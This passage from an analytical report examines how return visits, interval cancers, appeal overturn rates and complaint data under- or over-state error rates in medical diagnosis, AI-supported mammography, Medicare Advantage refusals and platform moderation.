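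A computer applies the rule to all the records, and the researchers draw a random sample of the visits it flags. Trained clinicians then read each patient's record, using a standard form, and decide whether the first doctor missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis. They usually judge this by whether the information available at the first visit should have led the doctor to the diagnosis or to further tests. If a patient had a stroke after going home but showed no detectable warning signs at the visit, the doctor made no error.

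Reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity in 39 of 82 flagged dizziness records (48%) and 31 of 104 flagged abdominal-pain records (30%). Most flagged records were therefore false alarms, although both rules describe quite specific and worrying sequences of events.

Zimolzak and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to imitate the reviewers. It could use about 150 items from each record, including laboratory values, vital signs and the times of visits. Some of these items came from the later hospital stay, so the model can sort old cases but cannot warn a doctor during the first visit. The model selected 39 of the dizziness records, and 36 of them contained a real missed opportunity, which raised precision to 92%. It selected 28 of the abdominal-pain records, and 26 of them contained one, which raised precision to 93%. A reviewer who read only the selected records would have read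 67 instead of 186 and found 62 of the 70 missed opportunities.

Those figures are probably too optimistic. Zimolzak and colleagues had so few labelled records that they combined the training and test records, and models usually do better on records they were trained on. With 148 candidate variables and only 82 dizziness records, some variables will match the reviewers' verdicts by chance. The researchers limited the model's complexity to reduce this risk, but they had not yet tested the model on patients from another health system.

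The reviewers also read only flagged records. The model kept 36 of the 39 dizziness errors that the rule had caught, but that count gives no information about errors the rule missed. If a doctor overlooked the signs of a stroke and the patient died at home, no reviewer would have read the record of that visit.

### The same event can mean different things

Several other studies measured the precision of return visits or readmissions as signs of diagnostic error. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (*Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, 2012) searched 212,165 visits at two US health systems for primary care visits followed within 14 days by either an unplanned hospital stay or an unscheduled return to a clinic or emergency room. Mahajan, White and colleagues (*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*,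 2025) studied children who returned to one of five US emergency departments within 10 days and were then admitted to the hospital.

*Impact of diagnostic errors on adverse outcomes* (Ahn, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied adults who returned to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital within a week and had another CT or MRI scan. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) tested the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used list of warning signs in hospital records, on 350 orthopedic admissions in Sweden. The list includes readmission within 30 days.

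| Signal | Study | Confirmed by reviewers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke admission within 30 days of a visit for dizziness | Zimolzak and colleagues | 39 of 82 | 48% |
| Admission within 10 days of a visit for abdominal pain with abnormal temperature | Zimolzak and colleagues | 31 of 104 | 30% |
| Return within 7 days with a repeat scan | Ahn and colleagues | 231 of 1,054 | 22% |
| Readmission within 30 days, counting harm from care | Unbeck and colleagues | 13 of 59 | 22% |
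| Unplanned admission within 14 days of a primary care visit | Singh and colleagues | 141 of 674 | 21% |
| Unscheduled return within 14 days of a primary care visit | Singh and colleagues | 36 of 669 | 5% |
| Child's return and admission within 10 days | Mahajan and colleagues | 60 of 1,996 | 3% |

The precision of return visits that end in admission ranges from 3% to 48%, although the event seems much the same everywhere. The mix of illnesses explains part of this range. Children often come back because an ordinary infection has progressed, as when a cold develops into bronchiolitis, and the reviewers did not count that as an error. The method of review also matters. In the children's study, reviewers set aside 95% of flagged records after a quick look and examined only 151 in detail, so they may have missed some errors. Mahajan and colleagues had expected a precision of about 6% for returns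 with admission, based on earlier research. Even among their five hospitals, the share of flagged records with a missed opportunity ranged from 0.6% to 4.4%. An organization that uses a precision figure from elsewhere could therefore be badly wrong about its own.

Ordinary return visits are weak evidence of error. *Inpatient Outcomes Following a Return Visit to the Emergency Department* cites estimates that only 5–10% of returns to emergency departments involve a possible deficiency in care. Singh and colleagues found a similar rate, 5%, for unscheduled returns to primary care.

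Precision also depends on how soon the patient comes back. In the Seoul study, reviewers found errors behind 27% of the returns within 72 hours but only 16% of those between 72 hours and seven days. Singh and colleagues chose a 14-day limit because their pilot reviews suggested that returns after three or four weeks had less to do with the original visit.

The Swedish figure from Unbeck and colleagues covers harm caused by care, such as infections and pressure sores, rather than missed diagnoses, although reviewers judged most of the harm preventable. A second team reviewed the same 350 admissions using an older method from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. It recorded 85 unplanned readmissions, compared with the first team's 59, and linked 25 of the 85 (29%) to harm. The two expert teams thus got different counts and different precision, even though readmission is a simple signal.

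### Errors without a return visit

To learn about sensitivity, researchers have to review visits that no trigger flagged. Singh and colleagues reviewed 614 such visits, mixed in with the others so that reviewers did not know which were flagged. The reviewers found errors in 13 of the 614 (2.1%). A visit followed by an unplanned hospital stay was about ten times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one.

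But far more visits were unflagged. One of the two health systems had about 106,000 visits in the year, and only 220 patients met the hospitalization rule. At a precision of 21%, about 46 of those patients had an error. If 2.1% of the other visits also contained errors, that adds more than 2,200 errors, and the trigger caught about 2% of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on 13 errors, and allowing for chance in that sample gives a range of about 1% to 4%. The true sensitivity could be even lower because, as Singh and colleagues point out, some misdiagnosed patients may have recovered without further care or gone to another institution, leaving reviewers no evidence of the error.

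Other triggers catch a much larger share of errors. Dhamanti, Zairina and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care*, describe a US study of rules for finding patients whose abnormal test results suggested cancer but who did not get timely follow-up. Reviewers checked records with and without delays, and estimated the rules' sensitivity at 69% for suspected colorectal cancer and 89% for suspected liver cancer. These errors are easier to detect because they appear in the record as an abnormal result with no follow-up, so detection doesn't depend on the patient falling ill or coming back.

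A trigger can also achieve high sensitivity by flagging most patients. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients based on Global Trigger Tool method* covered 480 patients, and its triggers flagged 138 of the 142 who had been harmed by a drug. They also flagged 178 patients who had not been harmed, so staff would have had to read two thirds of the records.

A later diagnosis can also signal that the first one was wrong. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, followed 1,204 patients from four Swiss emergency departments for 14 days. Standard diagnosis codes are arranged in a tree, and a program counted the steps between the emergency doctor's diagnosis and the later one. When it flagged every pair at least two steps apart, it caught all 101 patients whose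 diagnosis expert physicians judged to have changed substantially. It also flagged 162 others. In 88 of these false alarms the later diagnosis was just more precise, and in 60 it described a complication that the emergency doctor could not have foreseen.

The perfect sensitivity applies only to recorded changes in diagnosis. After leaving the emergency department, 303 patients had no hospital stay or other documented care, and the study counted their diagnoses as unchanged. A chatbot supplier makes the same assumption when it counts a silent customer's query as resolved. A changed diagnosis is also not always an error, since the first doctor may have had too little information. Marcin and colleagues note that the sensitivity and specificity of the usual triggers for diagnostic errors, such as unplanned return visits, remain largely unknown.

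### How far reviewers agree

All of these figures depend on the reviewers being right, but reviewers often disagree about diagnoses. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It was 0.4 in the Swiss study and 0.37 in the one by Singh and colleagues, where two physicians disagreed about 285 records and a third found an error in 30% of them. Those roughly 85 cases made up nearly half of the study's confirmed errors, so a different third physician might have changed the results noticeably.

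Reviewers can also overlook errors. Dhamanti and colleagues summarize a Dutch study of problems that arise when patients move between family doctors and hospitals. The study included 194 incidents that the researchers could identify objectively, for example because a letter to the family doctor was missing or late. Reviewers of the records found only 43 of them. If reviewers miss errors in both flagged and unflagged records, precision and the total number of errors are both higher than they appear.

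### Patients who return to another hospital

Most trigger studies rely on the records of one hospital or health system. Duseja, Bardach and colleagues (2015), in *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter*, used databases covering six US states, so they could follow patients between institutions. Within three days of an emergency visit, 8.2% of patients made another one, and 32% of those return visits were to a different institution. Counting only returns to the same institution would have given a rate of about 5.6%.

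Patients who distrust the first diagnosis may well be more likely to try another hospital. If so, errors would be more common among the uncounted returns than among the counted ones. A hospital with competitors nearby could also look better than an isolated one simply because its patients can go elsewhere.

Shared records recover some of the missing visits. *Validating a Patient-Reported Outcome Measure to Improve Emergency Department Asthma Care* cites a regional data exchange whose records showed 16% more emergency visits by very frequent patients than a single site's records did. Singh and colleagues tried to limit the problem by excluding patients of remote clinics, who were more likely to use outside hospitals at night.

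Even complete records don't show why a patient came back. Duseja and colleagues found that, after adjusting for patient risk, 24.8% of patients with skin infections returned in Florida, compared with 10.6% in Nebraska. They could not tell which returns were planned, which happened because patients had trouble seeing a family doctor, and which followed poor care.

### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

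Breast screening can provide a signal of error even when the patient does not return to the same clinic. Radiologists read a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either recall her for more tests or tell her that it looks normal. Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer. Evidence that an all-clear was wrong may come much later, as an *interval cancer*, a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. A program can count these cancers wherever doctors diagnose them, if a cancer registry records them reliably.

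Most interval cancers are not reading errors. Radiologists identify the ones that are by comparing the screening mammogram with the images taken at diagnosis. In *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers in population mammography screening*, Houssami and Hunter (2017) reviewed such studies and concluded that radiologists had missed about 20–25% of interval cancers at screening. In one of the larger studies, covering 1,012 cancers in Spain, reviewers classed 23% as missed and another 17% as showing minimal signs. The remaining 60% or so were not visible on the screening mammogram, and some were not visible on the images taken at diagnosis either.

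The share of cancers already visible on an earlier mammogram depends on what counts as visible. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the mammograms from 119 Swiss cases and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports a share as high as 50% in some studies, but that figure counts minor findings that looked harmless, and it covers cancers found at a later screening as well as interval cancers.

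Hindsight also raises the estimate of how many cancers were missed. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which radiologists who knew they were looking at interval cancers judged more of the earlier mammograms suspicious than colleagues who saw the same images during routine work. As with return visits, early signals are more likely to indicate errors. In a Dutch program, reviewers classed 31% of the cancers diagnosed in the first year after screening as missed, compared with 19% of those diagnosed in the second.

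### The MASAI trial

The largest test of AI against this signal is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload.

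| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that test. It is good evidence against a large increase, but it does not establish that AI support reduced the rate.

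Even a large drop in reading errors is hard to detect when most interval cancers were invisible at screening. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Suppose radiologists had missed 20 of those 93 and the rest had not been visible. If AI support had prevented half of the misses and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen to 83, a ratio of 0.89. The trial found almost exactly this ratio, but even with more than 100,000 women, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

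The difference in the share of cancers found was statistically significant. That share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might otherwise have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding such cancers, which doctors call overdiagnosis, raises the share without helping the women. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

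Radiologists also read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the readers. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which cut the reading workload by 44%. MASAI therefore tested whether AI can replace much of the second reading, and its interval-cancer rate cannot be used as an error rate for unreviewed AI decisions.

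A Norwegian study gives some idea of what the remaining radiologist contributes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), the software version used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a screening program let that version clear every examination scoring below 10 without a reader, it would miss the other 13%, and some of those would be found only as interval cancers. The program could set a lower cutoff or use the newer version, which gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers, but its errors would still take months or years to appear.

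Sánchez describes a trial in which an automated system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease, without a specialist checking its results at the clinic. The system identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. The researchers measured these rates directly, without waiting for patients to return with failing sight. At that sensitivity, about one in eight people with the disease would be wrongly cleared and have no immediate reason to question the result.

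## Appeals and reversed decisions

A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment knows about the decision straight away and can usually appeal, while someone wrongly given an all-clear may suspect nothing for months. Appeals also have an advantage over repeat contacts and return visits, because somebody has to look at the case again. A reversal suggests that the original decision was wrong.

Organizations usually publish the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of all decisions that they reverse, which is much lower if most people never appeal. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that were wrong. Estimating that share requires reviewing a sample that includes decisions nobody appealed.

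### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best data on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Many services require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve them before the patient receives them. Clinical staff review requests and insurers sometimes use AI, but the published figures don't separate human refusals from automated ones. The figures therefore can't give an error rate for software, but they do allow a comparison of appeals with errors.

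*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organization KFF, analyzes figures that insurers send to the government. According to these figures, insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

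| Measure, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Appealed refusals that insurers overturned | 80.7% |
| All refusals that insurers overturned | 9.3% |
| All requests that insurers refused and later approved | 0.7% |

None of these figures can be read as an error rate, because nobody appealed 88.5% of the refusals. Even if every overturned refusal was wrong and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

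The 80.7% also includes partial victories. About a quarter of the refusals in 2024 were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. If the patient appeals and gets two more sessions, the appeal counts as a success in the overturn rate, just as it would if the patient had won approval for an operation.

Insurers have since published figures for 2025 under a new federal rule. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The fall in Medicare Advantage from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, which have 69% of the members, while the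 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes urgent requests.

KFF also had to average the 2025 rates differently, weighting each insurer by its membership, because the new rule requires insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. If one insurer overturned 90% of 900 appeals and another of equal size overturned 40% of 100, their combined rate would be 85%, but an average weighted by membership would be 65%. Kaiser Permanente's few appeals probably have too much influence on the 2025 average for this reason. It overturned only 40% of appealed refusals that year, and its members had appealed just 1.6% of refusals the year before. Without the number of appeals, it is also impossible to work out what share of all refusals insurers reversed in 2025.

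### An audit of the refusals themselves

Unlike the appeal figures, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers refusals whether or not anyone appealed them. The HHS Office of Inspector General, a watchdog within the US health department, asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers to list every refusal they had issued in the first week of June 2019. It then randomly sampled 250 prior-authorization refusals and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. After it removed ineligible cases, such as duplicate claims, 247 prior-authorization refusals and 183 payment refusals remained.

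Experts in medical billing checked each refusal against Medicare's coverage rules, and also checked refused payments against the insurer's billing rules. When a case depended on medical need, a physician read the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree before the inspectors counted the service as necessary. The inspectors also recorded whether the insurer had reversed its refusal within about three months, before they asked for the files.

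| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible refusals in the week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Wrong (95% interval) | 13.3% (8.9–19.3%) | 18.1% (11.7–26.8%) |
| Wrong and reversed within three months (95% interval) | 2.8% (1.4–5.7%) | 6.3% (3.0–12.9%) |
| Share of wrong refusals reversed | 21% | 35% |

Reversals therefore identified about a fifth of the wrong prior-authorization refusals and about a third of the wrong payment refusals. These are imprecise estimates of sensitivity over a three-month observation window. If the error rates in the table are correct, the intervals for reversals imply a sensitivity of roughly 11% to 43% for prior authorization and 17% to 71% for payment. The audit is good evidence that reversals missed most of the wrong prior-authorization refusals, but it does not establish that they were more sensitive for payment refusals.

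In the same year, 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of prior-authorization refusals across Medicare Advantage, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. Treating that overturn rate as the error rate for all refusals would give a figure about six times the share that the inspectors found to be wrong. Overturned refusals made up between 6% and 7.5% of all refusals, about half the share that the inspectors found.

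The sample contained 30 wrong prior-authorization refusals, of which insurers had reversed nine. (Nine out of 30 is more than 21% because the inspectors sampled a smaller proportion of refusals from the largest insurers and weighted the results to compensate.) Insurers reversed all seven of the wrong refusals that were appealed. Of the 23 that nobody appealed, they reversed one after an inquiry from the provider and one after a conversation between doctors.

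Of the 26 wrong payment refusals, insurers had reversed 11 after the provider disputed them. They reversed another 12, which nobody had successfully challenged, after the inspectors asked for the files. The inspectors left those 12 out of their estimates because they could not know whether the insurers would otherwise have found the errors. Before the request, a count of reversals would have included only 11 of the 23 errors that the insurers soon acknowledged.

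Sixteen of the 26 came from errors in the insurers' processing systems, which makes them the closest cases in the audit to unreviewed automated decisions. One system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist and treated the therapist as outside the insurer's network. The claim was worth only $108, but the insurer investigated and found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. A fault in a program can produce the same wrong decision many times, so a single reversal is sometimes a sign of many more errors. If the insurer just pays the disputed claim without looking for the cause, the other providers remain unpaid.

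An organization can also miss reversals by counting only formal appeals. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 259,000 (0.5%) of 56.2 million payment refusals on appeal. Yet the inspectors estimated that 6.3% of payment refusals in the week they studied were both wrong and reversed. The main reason for the difference is probably that providers with a contract use the insurer's own dispute process, which is separate from an appeal.

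The audit's 13% is the share of prior-authorization refusals that were wrong by Medicare's coverage rules, and some of those might have been permissible. Many of the wrong refusals followed the insurer's own clinical criteria, such as a rule that patients must have an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare's rules contained no such requirement, but the guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell whether the government would have allowed insurers to add one. For coverage from 2024 onward, a federal rule bars prior-authorization requirements that make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare.

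The inspectors could also have missed some errors because of how they reviewed refusals. They generally accepted a refusal as right if the first physician thought the service unnecessary. If that physician thought it necessary, two more had to agree before the refusal counted as wrong. A mistake by one physician was therefore more likely to leave a wrong refusal undetected than to get a right one counted as wrong.

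### Why appealed decisions are unusual

Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that lawsuits that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. When both sides can see who is likely to win, they can save money by settling, so the remaining cases tend to be those with uncertain outcomes. They also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee conclude in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that research has largely confirmed the point about selection, but that neither the evidence nor most later models support the 50% figure. There is therefore no normal win rate against which to judge an organization's overturn rate.

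When an insurer realizes it will lose an appeal, it can reverse its refusal, and the case then counts as overturned. In a lawsuit, the equivalent case would probably settle and be left out of the trial statistics. High overturn rates are therefore less surprising at the first stage of an insurance appeal than they would be in court.

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives a reason to expect wrong decisions to be common among appeals. The people affected by a decision often know something about whether it was wrong. An appeals process uses that knowledge, and it takes few resources because reviewers look at only some of the cases.

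Suppose a treatment is worth $300 to a patient and an appeal costs $100 in time and trouble. A wrongly refused patient has a 90% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth $270 on average. A rightly refused patient has a 20% chance, so an appeal is worth only $60. If patients know whether they were wrongly refused, all the wrongly refused patients appeal and none of the others do. The overturn rate is then 90%, every reversal corrects an error, and 90% of the errors are corrected.

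Now suppose that only one in ten of the wrongly refused patients realizes the refusal was a mistake and appeals. The overturn rate is still 90%, but reversals now catch only 9% of the errors. In general, the share of errors that appeals catch is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, multiplied by the chance that such an appeal succeeds. The overturn rate doesn't show how many wrong decisions people leave unappealed. The 2022 audit looks much more like this second version of the example than the first.

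People also decide whether to appeal for reasons that have little to do with whether the decision was wrong. A large bill may make even a weak appeal worthwhile, and a clinic with experienced billing staff can appeal more easily than a patient recovering at home. Patients who never appeal may have accepted a correct refusal or may not have known they could appeal.

A low appeal rate does not always mean that only the strongest cases were appealed, so an analyst cannot reliably adjust for it. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, a lower appeal rate went with a higher success rate in 2022. According to KFF, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, but appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and supplies and won 63.9%. Medicare Advantage did not follow this pattern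 in 2024, when Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51.0%) among the large insurers.

### Nursing facilities and the 95% overturn rate

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) examined requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness or operation. It covered decisions from June 2024 by 19 insurers. These insurers have about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in this kind of care. They refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

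The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". Both statements are reasonable, but they do not show that 95% of the other refusals were also wrong. If every overturned refusal was an error, between 17% and 99% of all refusals were wrong. Unlike those of the 2022 audit, the published findings are based on what insurers did after appeals, and they include no independent medical review of the refusals that nobody appealed.

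KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these figures with those for two more expensive kinds of care. Multiplying the rates gives the last two columns.

| Service | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | All refusals overturned | All requests refused, then approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 8% |
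| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 2% |

Nursing-facility decisions look by far the worst by overturn rate. The shares of all refusals that were overturned are much closer together, at 13% to 17%. The order reverses when overturned refusals are measured against all requests, and patients seeking a long-term care hospital were about four times as likely to receive a refusal that the insurer later withdrew. The columns don't show which service had the most wrong refusals, but an organization that published only the overturn rate would leave out most of what a reader needs.

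Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. In the office's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer at 86% may have wrongly refused more requests. Or it may have been more willing to correct its mistakes, in which case the patients of the insurer at 14% were worse off.

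### What a reversal does and does not establish

A reviewer may reverse a decision because new documents have arrived. KFF notes that high overturn rates could mean that the original requests lacked the required paperwork. If the rules require a doctor to send a test result, an insurer that refuses a request without one makes no error, even if it approves the request once the result arrives.

A decision that was reversed after new documents arrived may still have been wrong when it was first made. In the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a CT scan for an 81-year-old with cancer, then reversed the refusal five weeks later, after the provider appealed and sent more information. The physician panel found that the original request had already contained enough evidence, though an analyst working from the appeal record might attribute the refusal to missing paperwork. In other cases, the insurer had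 asked for records already in its files.

Reversals can also reflect a difference of judgment. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs a nursing facility or could manage at home with visits from a nurse. If the rules leave room for both views, a second doctor can overturn the first decision without showing that it was wrong.

Sometimes an organization reverses a decision because contesting the appeal would cost too much. Medicare Advantage insurers have a particular reason to concede, because any refusal they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower their quality rating. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic review, which may help explain their lower overturn rates. This incentive can't fully explain the 95% overturn rate at nursing facilities, because the same review applies to rehabilitation and long-term care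 hospitals. But an average nursing-facility stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000, compared with $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, so an insurer also gives up less money when it concedes.

A rough calculation suggests that many reversals may not correct errors. In 2019, insurers overturned at least 6% of prior-authorization refusals, but the inspectors estimated that only 2.8% of refusals both broke Medicare's rules and were reversed. If the two figures were fully comparable, fewer than half of the reversals would have corrected an error. But the audit covered one week at 15 insurers and counted only reversals within three months. The interval around the 2.8% is also so wide that the share of reversals that corrected errors could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all.

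An upheld decision may also be wrong. The people who hear an appeal often work for the same organization, apply the same mistaken rule and rely on the same faulty data. In the 2022 audit, one insurer refused six times to pay for heart surgery that it had authorized in advance. Another insurer kept refusing a claim for an ambulance journey, which the provider submitted six times, because its system had calculated the distance by road instead of in air miles. Both insurers corrected the error only after the inspectors asked for the file. Until then, an analyst who treated repeated refusal as confirmation would have been especially confident that these decisions were right.

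### Removals by online platforms

Software alone makes most moderation decisions on social media platforms. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account in the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, the statement must identify the legal or contractual ground, say whether the platform used automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Online platforms also send their statements to a public database and publish totals in regular reports.

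*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok is the clearest example of automation, since it described 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Other platforms are harder to classify. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual, even though the decisions came almost instantly.

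Users can complain to the platform, which then reconsiders its decision. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed this way since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard analyzed the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The total leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

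TikTok handled 15.4 million of these complaints and reversed 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million decisions. The public database contains about 169 million decisions that TikTok took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but TikTok's report gives about 259 million. The reversals amount to 4.2% of the first total or 2.8% of the second. Both percentages are approximate because some complaints may concern decisions from an earlier period.

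YouTube's overturn rate was 9.6%, about a fifth of TikTok's. But YouTube received 7.0 million complaints and reported about 30 million decisions on users' content, so it reversed roughly 2.2% of those decisions, compared with 2.8% for TikTok. If the complaints also cover advertisements, for which YouTube reported another 48 million decisions, the share falls to 0.9%. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making "manifestly unfounded complaints". Maynard's figures do not show how many of YouTube's complaints were frivolous, but a large number would lower the overturn rate without making the original decisions any better.

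Platforms must also report how accurate their automated systems are, which allows a rough check. TikTok said that 97.6% of the content its systems flagged broke the rules, which implies that 2.4% of flags were wrong. That would be about 4.1 million wrong decisions if the total was 169 million, or 6.2 million if it was 259 million. TikTok reversed more decisions than that on appeal, even without counting any errors that users didn't appeal. Perhaps it reversed many decisions that its quality checks would call correct, or perhaps those checks were too lenient. The two sets of figures may also cover different decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found enough inconsistencies in the reports to make any of these explanations plausible. For example, YouTube reported that its systems found only 0.15% of the user content that broke its rules but 99.96% of the advertisements that did.

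Users who remain dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission says that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. In Maynard's figures for all the large platforms in the second half, 85.5% of 7,770 decided disputes went against the platform. Outside reviewers find errors in decisions that platforms defend, but they review very few of those decisions. In those six months, the platforms upheld their own decisions in about 27.6 million complaints and lost 6,641 disputes, or about one for every 4,000 decisions upheld. The users who went that far may have had unusually strong cases, so the 85.5% is a poor guide to the other upheld decisions, just as an insurer's overturn rate is a poor guide to the refusals that patients never appeal.

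## People who do not complain and customers who leave

An organization learns of a possible error through a complaint or an appeal only if the person affected decides to speak up. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization serves them badly. They can complain, which he called *voice*, or take their business elsewhere, which he called *exit*. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing poorly even though trucks competed with it. He suggested that the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway no longer heard from them.

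Many people neither complain nor leave. A shopper who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may say nothing and keep buying from the same shop. When a program wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, that person cannot take the claim to a rival agency. If they don't appeal, the agency's records look the same as they would after a correct refusal.

### The argument from silence

Organizations often treat a lack of complaints as evidence that their decisions are right, as chatbot suppliers do when they count silence as a resolution. The argument has four premises:

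1. People affected by a wrong decision notice that it is wrong.
2. They know that they can object.
3. They think an objection is worth the trouble.
4. They are able to object in time.

If all four were true of everyone, every wrong decision would lead to a complaint, so silence would mean that a decision was right. The experience of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, casts doubt on all four.

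People can't notice a decision that nobody tells them about. The IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate Delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2012) describes a program under which the agency declined to process about 900,000 tax returns in 2011 because they resembled a known fraud scheme. The agency did not notify the filers, and it later marked tens of thousands of the returns as legitimate. A vague notice may not help either. Some taxpayers with correct returns did not reply to IRS notices because they could not tell what the agency was asking.

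Many people also do not know that they have the right to object. In a survey that the IRS release cites, 55% of taxpayers did not believe they had any rights in dealing with the agency, and 61% did not know what their rights were.

Whether an objection is worth the trouble depends on the sum at stake, the chance of success and the wait. According to FedScoop's *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds* (2026), the IRS takes 20 months on average to process claims from victims of identity theft. Those victims did file claims, but someone who expects to wait that long for a small refund may reasonably decide not to file one.

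People who want to object may also fail to get through. When the IRS holds a return because it suspects identity theft, the taxpayer has to prove their identity, which they can do by phone. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Objectives Report to Congress* found that the phone line received 2.4 million calls during the 2026 filing season and staff answered 19% of them.

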